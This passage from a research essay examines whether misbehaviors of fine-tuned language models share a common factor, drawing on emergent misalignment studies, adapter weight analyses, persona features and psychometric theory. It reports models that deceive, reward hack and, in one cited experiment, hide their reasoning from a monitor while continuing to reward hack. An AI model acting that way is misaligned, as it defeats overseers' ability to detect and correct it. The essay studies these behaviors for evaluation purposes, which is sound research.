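To separate the effect of bad training answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself, the researchers also trained each model on control datasets. Twelve of the thirteen controls used the same prompts as the harmful dataset, with good answers in place of bad ones. On average, misbehavior rose by 0.233 after harmful training and fell by 0.023 after control training, while deception rose by 0.429 and fell by 0.114. This is strong evidence that the content of the answers caused the misbehavior. The only control that raised misbehavior much (by 0.275, in one model) was secure code, which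 was also the only one whose prompts differed from those of its harmful counterpart.

The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study and compared its rate of misaligned answers with its full profile. The rate predicted the size of the overall change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. It predicted particular behaviors much less well, explaining 79% of the variance in anti-human sentiment but only 28% in deception.

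Those two percentages limit how much a single factor could explain. With one factor, the squared correlation between two scores is the product of their communalities. The rate's communality must therefore be at least 0.79, and deception's can be at most 0.28 / 0.79 = 0.35. Even an evaluator who knew a fine-tune's exact position on this factor would predict its deception score with a typical error of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

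Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. This is partly because the eight questions are coarse. With that many ties among only 5,356 pairs, about half the fine-tunes probably scored exactly zero. For example, models trained on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18. A longer or harder set of questions would break many of these ties, so not all of the differing profiles are evidence for extra factors.

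### What the correlations in EMERGE describe

An appendix to the study analyzes the correlations between the eight changes. The first component explains 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviors load on it in the same direction. The second explains 9.8% and is mostly deception, and the third explains 4.1% and is mostly CBRN. Domingues and colleagues summarize this as an effective number of dimensions:

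(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ's are the eigenvalues. The result would be 1 if all eight behaviors moved in lockstep and 8 if none of them correlated. It was 1.63, compared with 7.38 for shuffled scores, which implies that a typical pair of behaviors correlates at about 0.75.

The first component mainly describes differences between base models, although it looks like the general factor an evaluator would want. The researchers subtracted each dataset's average before computing the correlations, which, as in the invented table, removes the differences between datasets and keeps those between base models. The base models differed greatly, with average changes from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, and their order was much the same on every dataset (an average rank correlation of 0.80). So the first component shows that some base models are more easily misaligned than others, in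 most respects at once. This could help a developer choose which model to fine-tune, but it would not help an evaluator compare fine-tunes of the same base model.

The 104 fine-tunes come from only eight base models, so they also contain much less independent information than the shuffled comparison assumes. Random scores for eight independent respondents would give about 4 effective dimensions, not the shuffled comparison's 7.38. The observed 1.63 is still clearly lower, but two unusual models, Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3.8-27B, strongly influence the details. In the published averages for the eight base models, deception correlates at 0.59, on average, with the other seven behaviors. Without those two models, this falls to −0.09, while the other seven still correlate with each other at 0.79.

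Both models may be special cases. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points of capability, and its share of coherent answers fell by 23 points, so some of its apparent misbehavior may come from damage to the model. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that their LoRA training couldn't affect much of it. Six models are far too few to establish that deception is independent of the rest, but the general factor is evidently only weakly related to deception.

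Judging errors may also partly explain why deception and CBRN stand apart. Both of the study's judges agreed least with a human labeler on these two behaviors. This explanation is tentative because the labeled sample had only about 22 responses per behavior.

The training data seems to affect which behaviors change. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code tended toward seeking control and violating privacy, while models trained on wrong advice tended to make directly harmful recommendations. Researchers could use EMERGE's scores to test whether this difference amounts to a second factor by subtracting each base model's average instead of each dataset's. But the thirteen datasets would then effectively be the respondents, and EMERGE fine-tuned each model on each dataset with only one random seed.

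### Two hundred public fine-tunes

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) assembled a collection much closer to the table an evaluator needs. They downloaded 213 adapters from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B-it. Most had nothing to do with misbehavior, such as those for medical questions, Kubernetes administration and talking like a pirate.

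The researchers ran each fine-tune and its base model on 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The change in a category is the fine-tune's average score minus the base model's. The researchers mainly wanted to train models to describe such changes in themselves, but their scores also form two tables, each covering fine-tunes of a single base model.

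In many categories, fine-tuning made the models somewhat riskier on average. For Qwen, the largest average increases in risk included disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. On copyright, however, both models became safer on average. Fine-tuning can make a model forget protected texts, so this may not reflect greater caution.

In many categories, the standard deviation of the changes was larger than their average. If changes follow a bell curve and the standard deviation equals the average, about one fine-tune in six becomes safer even though the average one becomes riskier, and a larger standard deviation raises that share. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new fine-tune has moved in the usual direction. The spread helps factor analysis, which needs columns that vary, but averages and standard deviations don't show whether the columns vary together.

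Yoshida and colleagues do not report those correlations, so neither their study nor EMERGE gives the figure an evaluator needs.

One of Yoshida and colleagues' results hints at the answer. They trained a simple classifier on nine of the categories to predict from a fine-tune's internal activations whether it had become safer, riskier or neither, then tested it on the other four. For fine-tunes it had seen in training, it was right about 65% of the time on both base models, compared with 44% to 45% for always guessing the most common label. For new fine-tunes, it did slightly worse than always guessing the most common label. A classifier would show this pattern if it had learned which fine-tunes were riskier overall and applied that to the new categories, which would work only if changes in different categories go together.

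Even a strong general factor in these tables might reflect only weaker refusal, because the 13 categories are subjects of harmful requests and the scores all measure willingness to comply. An evaluator could not use it to infer whether a fine-tuned model that answers more questions about malware also deceives its users.

The results would also depend on which adapters are included. Seventeen of the 121 Qwen adapters are checkpoints from a single project on multilingual training, so they differ partly in the amount of training. Others have names like "direct-refusal" and "thinksafe", which suggest they were trained to improve safety. If that training lowered all 13 scores, it could by itself produce a general factor, even if ordinary fine-tunes had none. An analyst could keep one checkpoint from each project and check whether the factor remains without the safety adapters.

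### Factors in the weights

Researchers can also compare fine-tunes without testing the models' behavior. A LoRA adapter adds a matrix of changes, ΔW, to each of many weight matrices in the model. Joining the entries of all these ΔW matrices gives one long vector per adapter, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the adapters are. Researchers can also apply an adapter at half strength, reverse it, or add it to another, so they can test any direction in this vector space on the model itself.

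*Persona Cartography* (2026) describes adapters that raise or lower each of the Big Five personality traits in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The target trait mostly rose steadily with the adapter's strength, and combined adapters had roughly the sum of their separate effects. Some of the changes are relevant to safety, such as changes in how much frustration a model showed when moved along the neuroticism direction and in its sycophancy when moved along the agreeableness direction.

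This is good evidence that one small change to the weights can shift a group of behaviors together. But the researchers chose the five traits beforehand, so the adapters cannot show which behaviors ordinary fine-tuning moves together. *Persona Cartography* also includes an exploratory analysis with four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. Its data came from sampled runs of a model, so those factors describe how behavior varies between conversations, and fine-tunes may vary in other ways.

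A larger project trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, but its results appear only in an unpublished draft, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), and some supporting notes. One hundred of the adapters correspond to adjectives that psychologists use as standard markers of the Big Five, and 34 to other trait words. For each word, another model wrote a short description of a character and then pairs of answers, one in character and one from the opposite character. Training taught Qwen to prefer the in-character answer.

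The researchers factor-analyzed the similarities between the 134 weight changes, with the adapters as columns and the individual weights as rows. The weights serve as the respondents, but the number of independent respondents is unknown. Parallel analysis requires that number, so the researchers had to assume it. The analysis retained nine factors under one assumption and five under a more cautious one. The project mainly uses the five-factor solution.

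The table compares each factor with the closest Big Five trait. The last two columns show how a judge's 1-to-7 rating of the relevant trait changed when the researchers subtracted the factor's direction from the model's weights or added it. The draft overstates the size of these weight changes. *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both* later corrected this, reporting that each change was as large as one ordinary adapter.

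| Factor | Closest Big Five trait | Congruence | Rating when subtracted | Rating when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 | −2.1 | +1.5 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 | −3.5 | +0.7 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 0.41 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| Imagination | Intellect | 0.68 | −2.1 | +1.1 |

All five congruences are poor by the usual standards for Tucker's coefficient, so the factors resemble the Big Five only loosely. The congruences are still well above chance, since random loadings on 100 adjectives would typically give values within about 0.1 of zero.

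Two sets of control adapters help explain where the factors come from. For the first set, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs, so the training data no longer favored any character. These adapters had no factors. For the second set, they left each dataset intact but assigned it to the wrong trait word. These adapters had as rich a structure as the originals, and their factors matched the original ones almost perfectly (0.98 to 1.00) once the researchers labeled each adapter by the data it was trained on.

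The factors therefore depend on consistent training data, and they may largely reflect how the model that wrote the data imagines a warm or a fearful person. A researcher who starts with Big Five adjectives and recovers something like the Big Five learns little about fine-tunes on legal advice or code. Traits closer to alignment were also harder to place. *Weight-space geometry*, an index of the project's findings, lists four preregistered predictions about adapters for "sycophantic", "obsequious", "power-seeking" and "corrigible", and two of the predictions failed.

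The pattern of similarities among adapters replicated across random seeds, although the weight changes themselves overlapped little. The researchers retrained 40 of the traits from a different random starting point. Each new adapter was closer to its original than to any of the other 133, but the average cosine between the two versions was only 0.018. A low cosine is expected because a LoRA adapter can change the weights only within a small subspace that depends largely on its starting point, and two random subspaces here overlap by about 64 / 2,560 = 0.025. The similarities among the adapters from one starting point had a correlation above 0.99 with those from the other.

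persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n plus*, the model card for a Llama 3.1 adapter, has a similar result. Four adapters trained for the same trait with different seeds had an average cosine of about 0.12. This is a serious obstacle to analyzing the weights of public fine-tunes. The 121 Qwen adapters come from many people, who presumably used different starting points, so two that behave almost identically could look unrelated.

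### From weights to behavior

The project's behavioral results are weaker than its geometric results, which the researchers say replicate. Adding or subtracting a factor usually moved the intended trait, but subtracting any factor also lowered the ratings for conscientiousness and intellect, which could be a sign of general damage. About 59% of the responses stopped mid-sentence because they hit a length limit. The researchers also concluded that the behavioral effects are not additive. In ten mixtures of directions for the five traits, the actual effect typically differed from the sum of the separate effects by 53% of that sum, about 2.5 times as much as noise in the judge's ratings would explain.

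*Persona Cartography* found instead that combinations were roughly additive. The two projects used different models, training data and tests, which may explain the disagreement. A mixture of five directions may also push a model further from its normal state than a pair does.

The factors reappeared in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers gave the original Qwen, before fine-tuning, each character description as a prompt and recorded how its activations changed. After they rotated and rescaled one set of factor positions to fit the other, the positions of the 134 traits in the weights accounted for 74% of the variance in their positions in the activations, compared with 4% for shuffled traits. The match is striking, but it may partly come from the wording of the character descriptions, which were the same for both sets of positions.

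Neither kind of structure implies the same structure in behavior. For a small change in the weights, the changes in a model's scores are approximately

d = Jδ

where δ lists the changes in the weights and J gives the effect of each weight on each score. If C is the covariance matrix of the weight changes across fine-tunes, the covariance matrix of the score changes is

JCJ'

The factors in C can be quite different from those in JCJ'. Suppose fine-tunes vary in two unrelated directions, with variances of 9 and 1. A step in the first direction changes only the model's tone, while a step in the second raises deception by 0.3 and dangerous content by 0.2. In a factor analysis of the weights, tone would be the first factor and account for 90% of the variance. A factor analysis of the two misbehavior scores would find only the second direction, and the two scores would be perfectly correlated.

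Adapters trained with different seeds change the weights in nearly unrelated ways but have similar effects on behavior. A large change in activations, like a large change in weights, may have little effect on the answers. The formula also assumes small changes, and the mixtures whose effects did not add up suggest that whole adapters are often too large for it.

To skip some behavior tests, an evaluator needs to know how behavior scores correlate. Factors in the weights or activations could become a substitute that takes less work, but only after someone has linked them to those scores in models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes.

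Yoshida and colleagues have released their dataset, so a first estimate would not require new training. An analyst would correlate the 13 changes across the Qwen fine-tunes, do the same for the Gemma fine-tunes, and compare the loadings. To extend the result beyond refusal, the analyst would need to run the same adapters on tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

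## Whether a factor is a cause of behavior

If this analysis found a strong general factor in the Qwen fine-tunes, an evaluator could use it to predict scores without knowing why the behaviors are correlated. But a developer who wants to train the misbehavior away needs to know whether anything inside the model corresponds to the factor, because otherwise the training has nothing to change.

Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence. Spearman attributed the positive correlations between people's test scores to a general intelligence, *g*, that affects every test. Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival explanation in 1916, but it received little attention. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, even write that Spearman's basic idea went unchallenged for almost a century.

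### Three explanations of the same correlations

Spearman explained correlated scores by a common cause. Several thermometers agree because the temperature affects all of them. Similarly, a single disposition might affect a model's scores for deception, harmful advice and sycophancy. Psychologists call such a factor "reflective". *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that a "formative" factor is instead a consequence of the scores. An economic index is formative because it summarizes an economy without causing anything in it.

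Thomson thought that each test draws on many small, unrelated causes, which he called bonds, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, every bond has an equal chance of being part of a given test. Suppose there are 10,000 bonds of equal size, and that deception depends on a random 6,400 of them and harmful advice on a random 4,900. The two behaviors will share about 3,136 bonds, so their correlation is

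3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

In general, if two behaviors depend on shares p and q of the bonds, their correlation is √p × √q. In a one-factor model, the correlation is also a product of two numbers, the behaviors' loadings, so √p and √q correspond to loadings. The four invented misbehavior scores have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Shares of 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% therefore reproduce every correlation among them, even though no single cause affects all four.

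The third explanation is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. Abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow, as language helps a child to reason and reasoning helps the child to learn language. In the version that van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) give in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

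Here xᵢ is the final level of one ability, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. If four abilities have uncorrelated K's of equal variance and every M is 0.2, every pair of final levels correlates at 0.67, and a factor analysis finds one general factor with loadings of 0.82. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances, so no fit index can distinguish them.

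Something similar could happen when a language model learns by reinforcement. Cheating on coding tests earns more reward if the model also hides the cheating, and having cheating to hide makes deception more rewarding. Reward hacking and deception would then grow together without a common disposition causing both.

After a century, researchers still disagree about what *g* is. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to the sampling explanation, saying that some very narrow tests, which should involve few bonds, also load highly on *g*. Gilles Gignac objected to mutualism, arguing that *g* is already stable at age three, before the abilities have had long to strengthen each other, but van der Maas and Kan dispute this. Van der Maas and colleagues think all three mechanisms may contribute.

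### Factor indeterminacy

Even if the scores have a common cause, they do not determine exactly where each language model stands on it. The one-factor model for four scores has five unobserved variables (the factor and the leftover part of each score), and four known values are not enough to determine all five.

The best possible estimate of the factor from the four invented scores accounts for 78% of the factor's variance. The part of the factor that makes up the other 22% is uncorrelated with every score, so reversing that part's sign for every language model produces a second variable that satisfies the factor model equally well. The two variables have a correlation of only 0.57, the difference between the two shares before rounding. Two researchers might therefore identify the factor with different properties inside the language models, and both could be consistent with all the data.

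With ten tests like each of the four, the lowest possible correlation between two such variables rises to 0.95. Testing more models does not raise it, because this calculation already assumes that the loadings are known perfectly.

### What an intervention would show

An experiment can distinguish between explanations that fit the same correlations. If a treatment affects the scores only through the factor and changes the factor by δ, it must change each score by that score's loading times δ. Dividing each change by its loading must therefore give δ for every score. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) prove this in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*. The result holds for anything related to the scores only through the factor, including later outcomes. They applied it to a life-satisfaction questionnaire and later deaths, and found strong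 evidence against a single underlying satisfaction that accounts for the link between the two.

For the four misbehavior scores, a treatment that lowers the factor by 0.5 should lower deception by 0.40, harmful advice by 0.35, sycophancy by 0.30 and reward hacking by 0.25. If only reward hacking fell, the hypothesis of a single common cause would be wrong, however well the one-factor model had fitted. Requiring the scores to fall in these proportions is the same condition as scalar invariance, with treated and untreated models as the two groups.

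In the mutualism example, raising one K by 1 raises that ability by 1.25 and each of the others by only 0.42, although all four have the same loading. But a treatment that raised all four K's equally would raise all four abilities equally, as a common cause would. Under sampling, a treatment that affects a random selection of bonds also changes standardized scores in proportion to their loadings, as a common cause would, while one that affects only the bonds behind deception does not. Changes that are not proportional to the loadings are therefore evidence against a single common cause, but proportional changes are evidence for one only if the treatment was narrow.

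### Training for beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues, who found only weak correlations among OpenAI's models, also ran some of the best training experiments on this question. They had a language model write conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

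The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers had built independently, by 9.1 percentage points on average. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were significant. When the special conversations were all about health, the model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. The table shows four results from outside health. Higher scores are better.

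| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training | Gain in points | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 26.4 | 1.44 |
| Avoiding deception in the chain of thought | 0.595 | 0.663 | 6.8 | 0.29 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | 4.3 | 1.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 3.7 | 0.31 |

The last gain was not significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried the reverse, leaving out all conversations about health and science, and health scores still improved. In another control, they kept the original conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and instruction-following. This produced no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, while the beneficial-trait reward produced significant gains on seven, so the conversations alone do not explain the improvement.

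Some of the improvement came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. On prompts that neither model refused, scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average, but seven of those 20 evaluations measured traits that the training had directly rewarded. Without those seven, the average gain was 0.061, and the gains for scheming and for deception in the chain of thought were close to zero. The gains were also smaller on the 16 evaluations built from real usage (3.6 points) than on the other 37 (about 11.5 points).

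Even so, if training a model to behave well in conversations about health also makes it cheat less at programming, it must have learned something that affects both. The experiments therefore support shared causes, though not necessarily a single one, since mutualism and overlapping bonds would also allow the effects of training to spread from one behavior to another.

The results don't show whether the gains were proportional to the loadings, because Jagadeesh and colleagues name some evaluations with high loadings but don't publish the values. The comparison would also depend on the scale. In percentage points, reward hacking improved six times as much as the alignment questions, where the baseline was already near the maximum, but in log odds the two gains were about equal. The training also rewarded many good traits at once. Training on truthfulness alone, then measuring fairness and reward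 hacking, would be more informative.

Another of their experiments allows a rough check without any loadings. If a single factor carries the effect, bad medical training must lower the scores in the same ratios in any two models. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave such training to a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and to the beneficial-trait model, with these results outside health:

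| Evaluation | Change without reinforcement learning | Change in the beneficial-trait model |
|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The general misalignment score fell more than the Model Spec score in the first model but only half as much in the second. This is only weak evidence against a single factor with fixed loadings, because ceiling effects and sampling error could also change the ratio of the two drops.

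### Features inside the model

A common cause should also be visible inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues searched for one in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they took 1,000 that became more active after training on bad answers. They then steered the original model by adding each feature to its activations, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

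The most powerful feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. According to OpenAI's summary, subtracting the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code but worked less well after training on bad legal advice.

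The other nine features make a single cause less likely. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal actions without reducing its accuracy, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce it. Obviously wrong training answers tended to activate the sarcasm features, and subtly wrong ones tended to activate a feature for understatement. No fine-tuned model showed the same pattern of misbehavior as steering with any one feature produced. Wang and colleagues also chose the ten features by their effect on an overall misalignment score, which favored broad features.

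Retraining results support the same conclusion. Briefly retraining the insecure-code model on correct health advice reduced its misalignment to 0.5%, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. Something was sustaining the narrow habit of writing insecure code after the broad misbehavior had nearly disappeared.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to safety and being an assistant. The result is therefore not limited to GPT-4o, but here too it involves several features rather than one.

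Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning changes a model's character more than its knowledge. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers that GPT-5 had written as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. Training on the evil answers caused far more misalignment than training on wrong advice, which caused almost none. The evil answers also left scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged. The misalignment is less surprising than it sounds, because the instructions for the evil answers called for malice and suffering, so the training data already contained misaligned behavior.

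Su and colleagues found that models trained to play a character that flatters or makes things up gave usable help with 45% to 81% of malicious requests when the prompt was written to suit that character, compared with none for the original models. But the original models had no fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on good answers might also have weakened refusals. Su and colleagues also found that activations along an "evil" direction rose with the amount of evil behavior, though they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Their "latent variable" is a hypothesis about the mechanism rather than a factor, because they did not estimate it from correlations among tests.

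Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for parts of the network involved in misalignment across different fine-tunes. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads (components that move information between words) by how far each pushed the original model's activations toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes, when even one would be very unlikely if the rankings were unrelated.

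Next they replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. They did the same for random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

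The heads clearly matter, but more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained without them. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. Transplanting their output from one fine-tune into another restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The evidence comes from one base model with one training run per dataset, and the replacement and transplant tests used only nine prompts.

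Haseeb and Tahir show that different training data can cause misalignment through the same heads. But a general factor requires different behaviors to share a cause, which a single misalignment score does not measure. Replacing the heads and then measuring deception, sycophancy and reward hacking separately would test whether the three share a cause and whether they fall in proportion to their loadings on the factor.

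### Personas as an explanation

None of this explains why a model would have a feature that links bad car advice to bank robbery. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a theory in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic. They propose that a language model first learns to predict text by all kinds of people and characters, and so learns which traits go together. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Formally, the theory treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant, giving more weight to characters likely to produce the answer in the example and less to the others.

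Suppose there are only three possible characters, and the training data contain insecure code that nobody asked for. (The numbers are invented.)

| Character | Weight at the start | Chance of writing such code | Weight after two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| Careless | 1% | 50% | 49% |

If the malicious character deceives users 80% of the time and the other two do so 2% of the time, the overall rate of deception rises from 3% to 40%, although neither example involved deception. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it, so the weights would have stayed the same. This fits the finding that insecure code requested for educational purposes did not cause broad misalignment.

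The theory allows more than one general factor. When each behavior's rate is a weighted average over three fixed characters, fine-tuning can change the rates in two independent ways, because the weights must add up to 100%. More characters allow more factors. Training that favors the malicious character would raise deception, while training that favors the careless one would mainly raise errors. The toxic and sarcastic features in GPT-4o similarly had different effects.

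Marks and colleagues cite striking evidence from a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. The only reason for those two behaviors to share a cause is that they go together in old texts. But the theory is hard to refute. When models make mistakes no person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is portraying the Assistant badly. That may be right, but a theory that can explain both humanlike and unhumanlike behavior needs sharper predictions. One option is to measure how traits correlate across characters in the pretraining text and check whether the same correlations appear across fine-tunes.

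They also leave open whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything a model does. If the underlying network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, tests of the Assistant's traits could miss those goals.

### A thousand dimensions

In *Thousand-dimensional structure*, a research agenda for the organization Resolution, Africa and Irving (2026) reject the idea of a single dimension from good to evil. They hope that roughly a thousand dimensions describe how a model's behaviors are linked, and these dimensions would be far easier to study than trillions of weights. They guessed at a thousand as a useful scale rather than deriving it from data.

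They also give the main objection to using such dimensions. If developers measure a thousand of them and train a model toward the right point, the bad behavior may move into another thousand that nobody measures. In one experiment they cite, a model trained against a monitor that read its reasoning learned to hide its reasoning and continued to reward hack. A factor score has the same weakness, because training can improve results on the tests behind the score by changing only what is specific to those tests, without changing the disposition.

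Africa and Irving still expect useful structure, because behaviors are linked in the text models learn from, and learning the links helps a model predict that text. Emergent misalignment and the training results from OpenAI both suggest that changing one behavior changes many others. Developers also train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a good starting point might lead to good successors. Africa and Irving concede that the structure can't stay the same up to superintelligence, since the original text describes only human-level behavior.

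To reduce the risk of hidden misbehavior, they recommend "gentle measurement", or not training against the signals used to see what a model is doing. The 53 evaluations from OpenAI partly meet this standard, because other people built them and the training did not target them directly. Results on these evaluations generally improved, so the misbehavior probably did not just move from the trained traits into the behaviors those tests measure, but it could have moved somewhere that none of the 53 covers.

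Factor analysis could not find a thousand dimensions in any of the existing tables. Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviors can yield at most 37 dimensions, and changes across 121 Qwen adapters can yield at most 120, however many tests there are. Estimating a thousand would require well over a thousand different tests and at least as many fine-tunes.

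## Predicting which fine-tunes will generalize badly

To use a factor to predict a new fine-tune's behavior, an evaluator needs loadings estimated from other fine-tunes and a few test scores from the new one.

### The procedure

1. Collect a panel of fine-tunes of one base model, trained on as many different datasets as possible.
2. Run every fine-tune in the panel on every behavior test and record its change from the base model. Keep the mean and standard deviation of each column.
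3. Fit the factors, choosing the number that best predicts the scores of fine-tunes left out of the fitting.
4. Choose a short test, made up of the behaviors that reveal most about the factors.
5. Run the short test on the new fine-tune, and standardize its scores with the panel's means and standard deviations.
6. Estimate the new fine-tune's factor scores.
7. Multiply them by the loadings of the untested behaviors to get forecasts, and attach an interval to each.
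8. Check whether the short-test scores fit the model. If they don't, discard the forecasts and run all the tests.

The first three steps take a lot of work, but an evaluator does them only once for each base model. A panel of 100 fine-tunes and 20 behaviors takes 2,000 test runs. If the evaluator can then test each new fine-tune on five behaviors instead of 20, the 15 runs saved each time add up to the panel's 2,000 after about 133 fine-tunes. This might suit a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but not someone with a single fine-tune to assess.

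The procedure also assumes that the panel's loadings and intercepts hold for the new fine-tune, which a single respondent can't confirm.

### Continuing the four-score example

The usual estimate of the factor scores, called the regression method, is

η̂ = ΦΛ'Σ⁻¹(x − μ)

Here x, μ, Λ and Σ cover only the tests in the short test. The inverse of the covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, reduces the weight of tests that largely repeat each other. With one factor and standardized scores z, the formula simplifies to

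η̂ = (λ₁z₁/ψ₁ + … + λₚzₚ/ψₚ) / (1 + λ₁²/ψ₁ + … + λₚ²/ψₚ)

where λ is a test's loading and ψ = 1 − λ² is the variance that the factor leaves unexplained.

In the earlier example of four invented misbehavior scores, a new fine-tune scores 2 standard deviations above the panel's mean on deception, harmful advice and sycophancy, and nobody has tested it for reward hacking.

| Score | λ | ψ | λ/ψ | λ²/ψ |
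|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.22 | 1.78 |
| Harmful advice | 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.37 | 0.96 |
| Sycophancy | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Total | | | 4.53 | 3.30 |

The factor score is 2 × 4.53 / (1 + 3.30) = 2.11. It is above 2 because a fine-tune at exactly 2 on the factor would score only 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 on average. The three scores of 2 alone would give an estimate of about 2.75, but the 1 in the denominator pulls it toward the mean because extreme fine-tunes are rare.

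Reward hacking has a loading of 0.5, so the forecast is 0.5 × 2.11 = 1.05. The three tests capture 3.30 / 4.30 = 77% of the factor's variance and leave 23% uncertain. The forecast error therefore has a variance of 0.5² × 0.23 + 0.75 = 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.90. The 95% interval runs from −0.71 to 2.82, so this fine-tune could reward hack somewhat less than average or far more.

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 0.75, the variance in reward hacking that the factor doesn't explain. The three tests explain 77% of the factor's variance, but reward hacking has a communality of only 0.25, so they explain only 0.25 × 77% = 19% of its variance. Adding more tests of the factor could never bring the standard deviation below 0.87. If reward hacking had a loading of 0.9 instead, the same three tests would explain 62% of its variance and the standard deviation would be 0.62.

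Suppose the evaluator worries about reward hacking more than 2 standard deviations above the mean. About 2.3% of all fine-tunes in the panel would be that bad. The chance is 15% for the fine-tune with three bad scores, which is a good reason to test it for reward hacking next. The chance is still 1.3% for a fine-tune with average scores on all three tests, so average scores do little to justify skipping the reward hacking test.

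A second fine-tune, with scores of 3.5, 1 and 0, has almost the same factor score (2.13) and forecast, but its scores fit the model badly. The misfit is the sum of the squared errors, each divided by ψ, at the factor position that best reproduces the three scores. If the model is right, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. It is 0.3 for the first fine-tune and 10.6 for the second, and only 0.5% of fine-tunes would have a sum that high under the model. The check plays the same role as the person-fit statistics for individual prompts. A high sum means the forecast is unreliable, whether or not the fine-tune is dangerous.

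All these probabilities assume bell-shaped scores. Real misbehavior rates often cluster near zero with a few very high values, so it is safer to base the intervals on forecast errors for fine-tunes left out of the panel.

### Simple predictors that do almost as well

A factor score can predict well without improving on simpler methods. In the example, where the one-factor model is exactly right, simpler methods predict almost as well as the factor score.

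| Predictor of reward hacking | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Deception score alone | 16.0% |
| Plain average of the three scores | 18.6% |
| Factor score from the three scores | 19.2% |
| Exact position on the factor | 25.0% |

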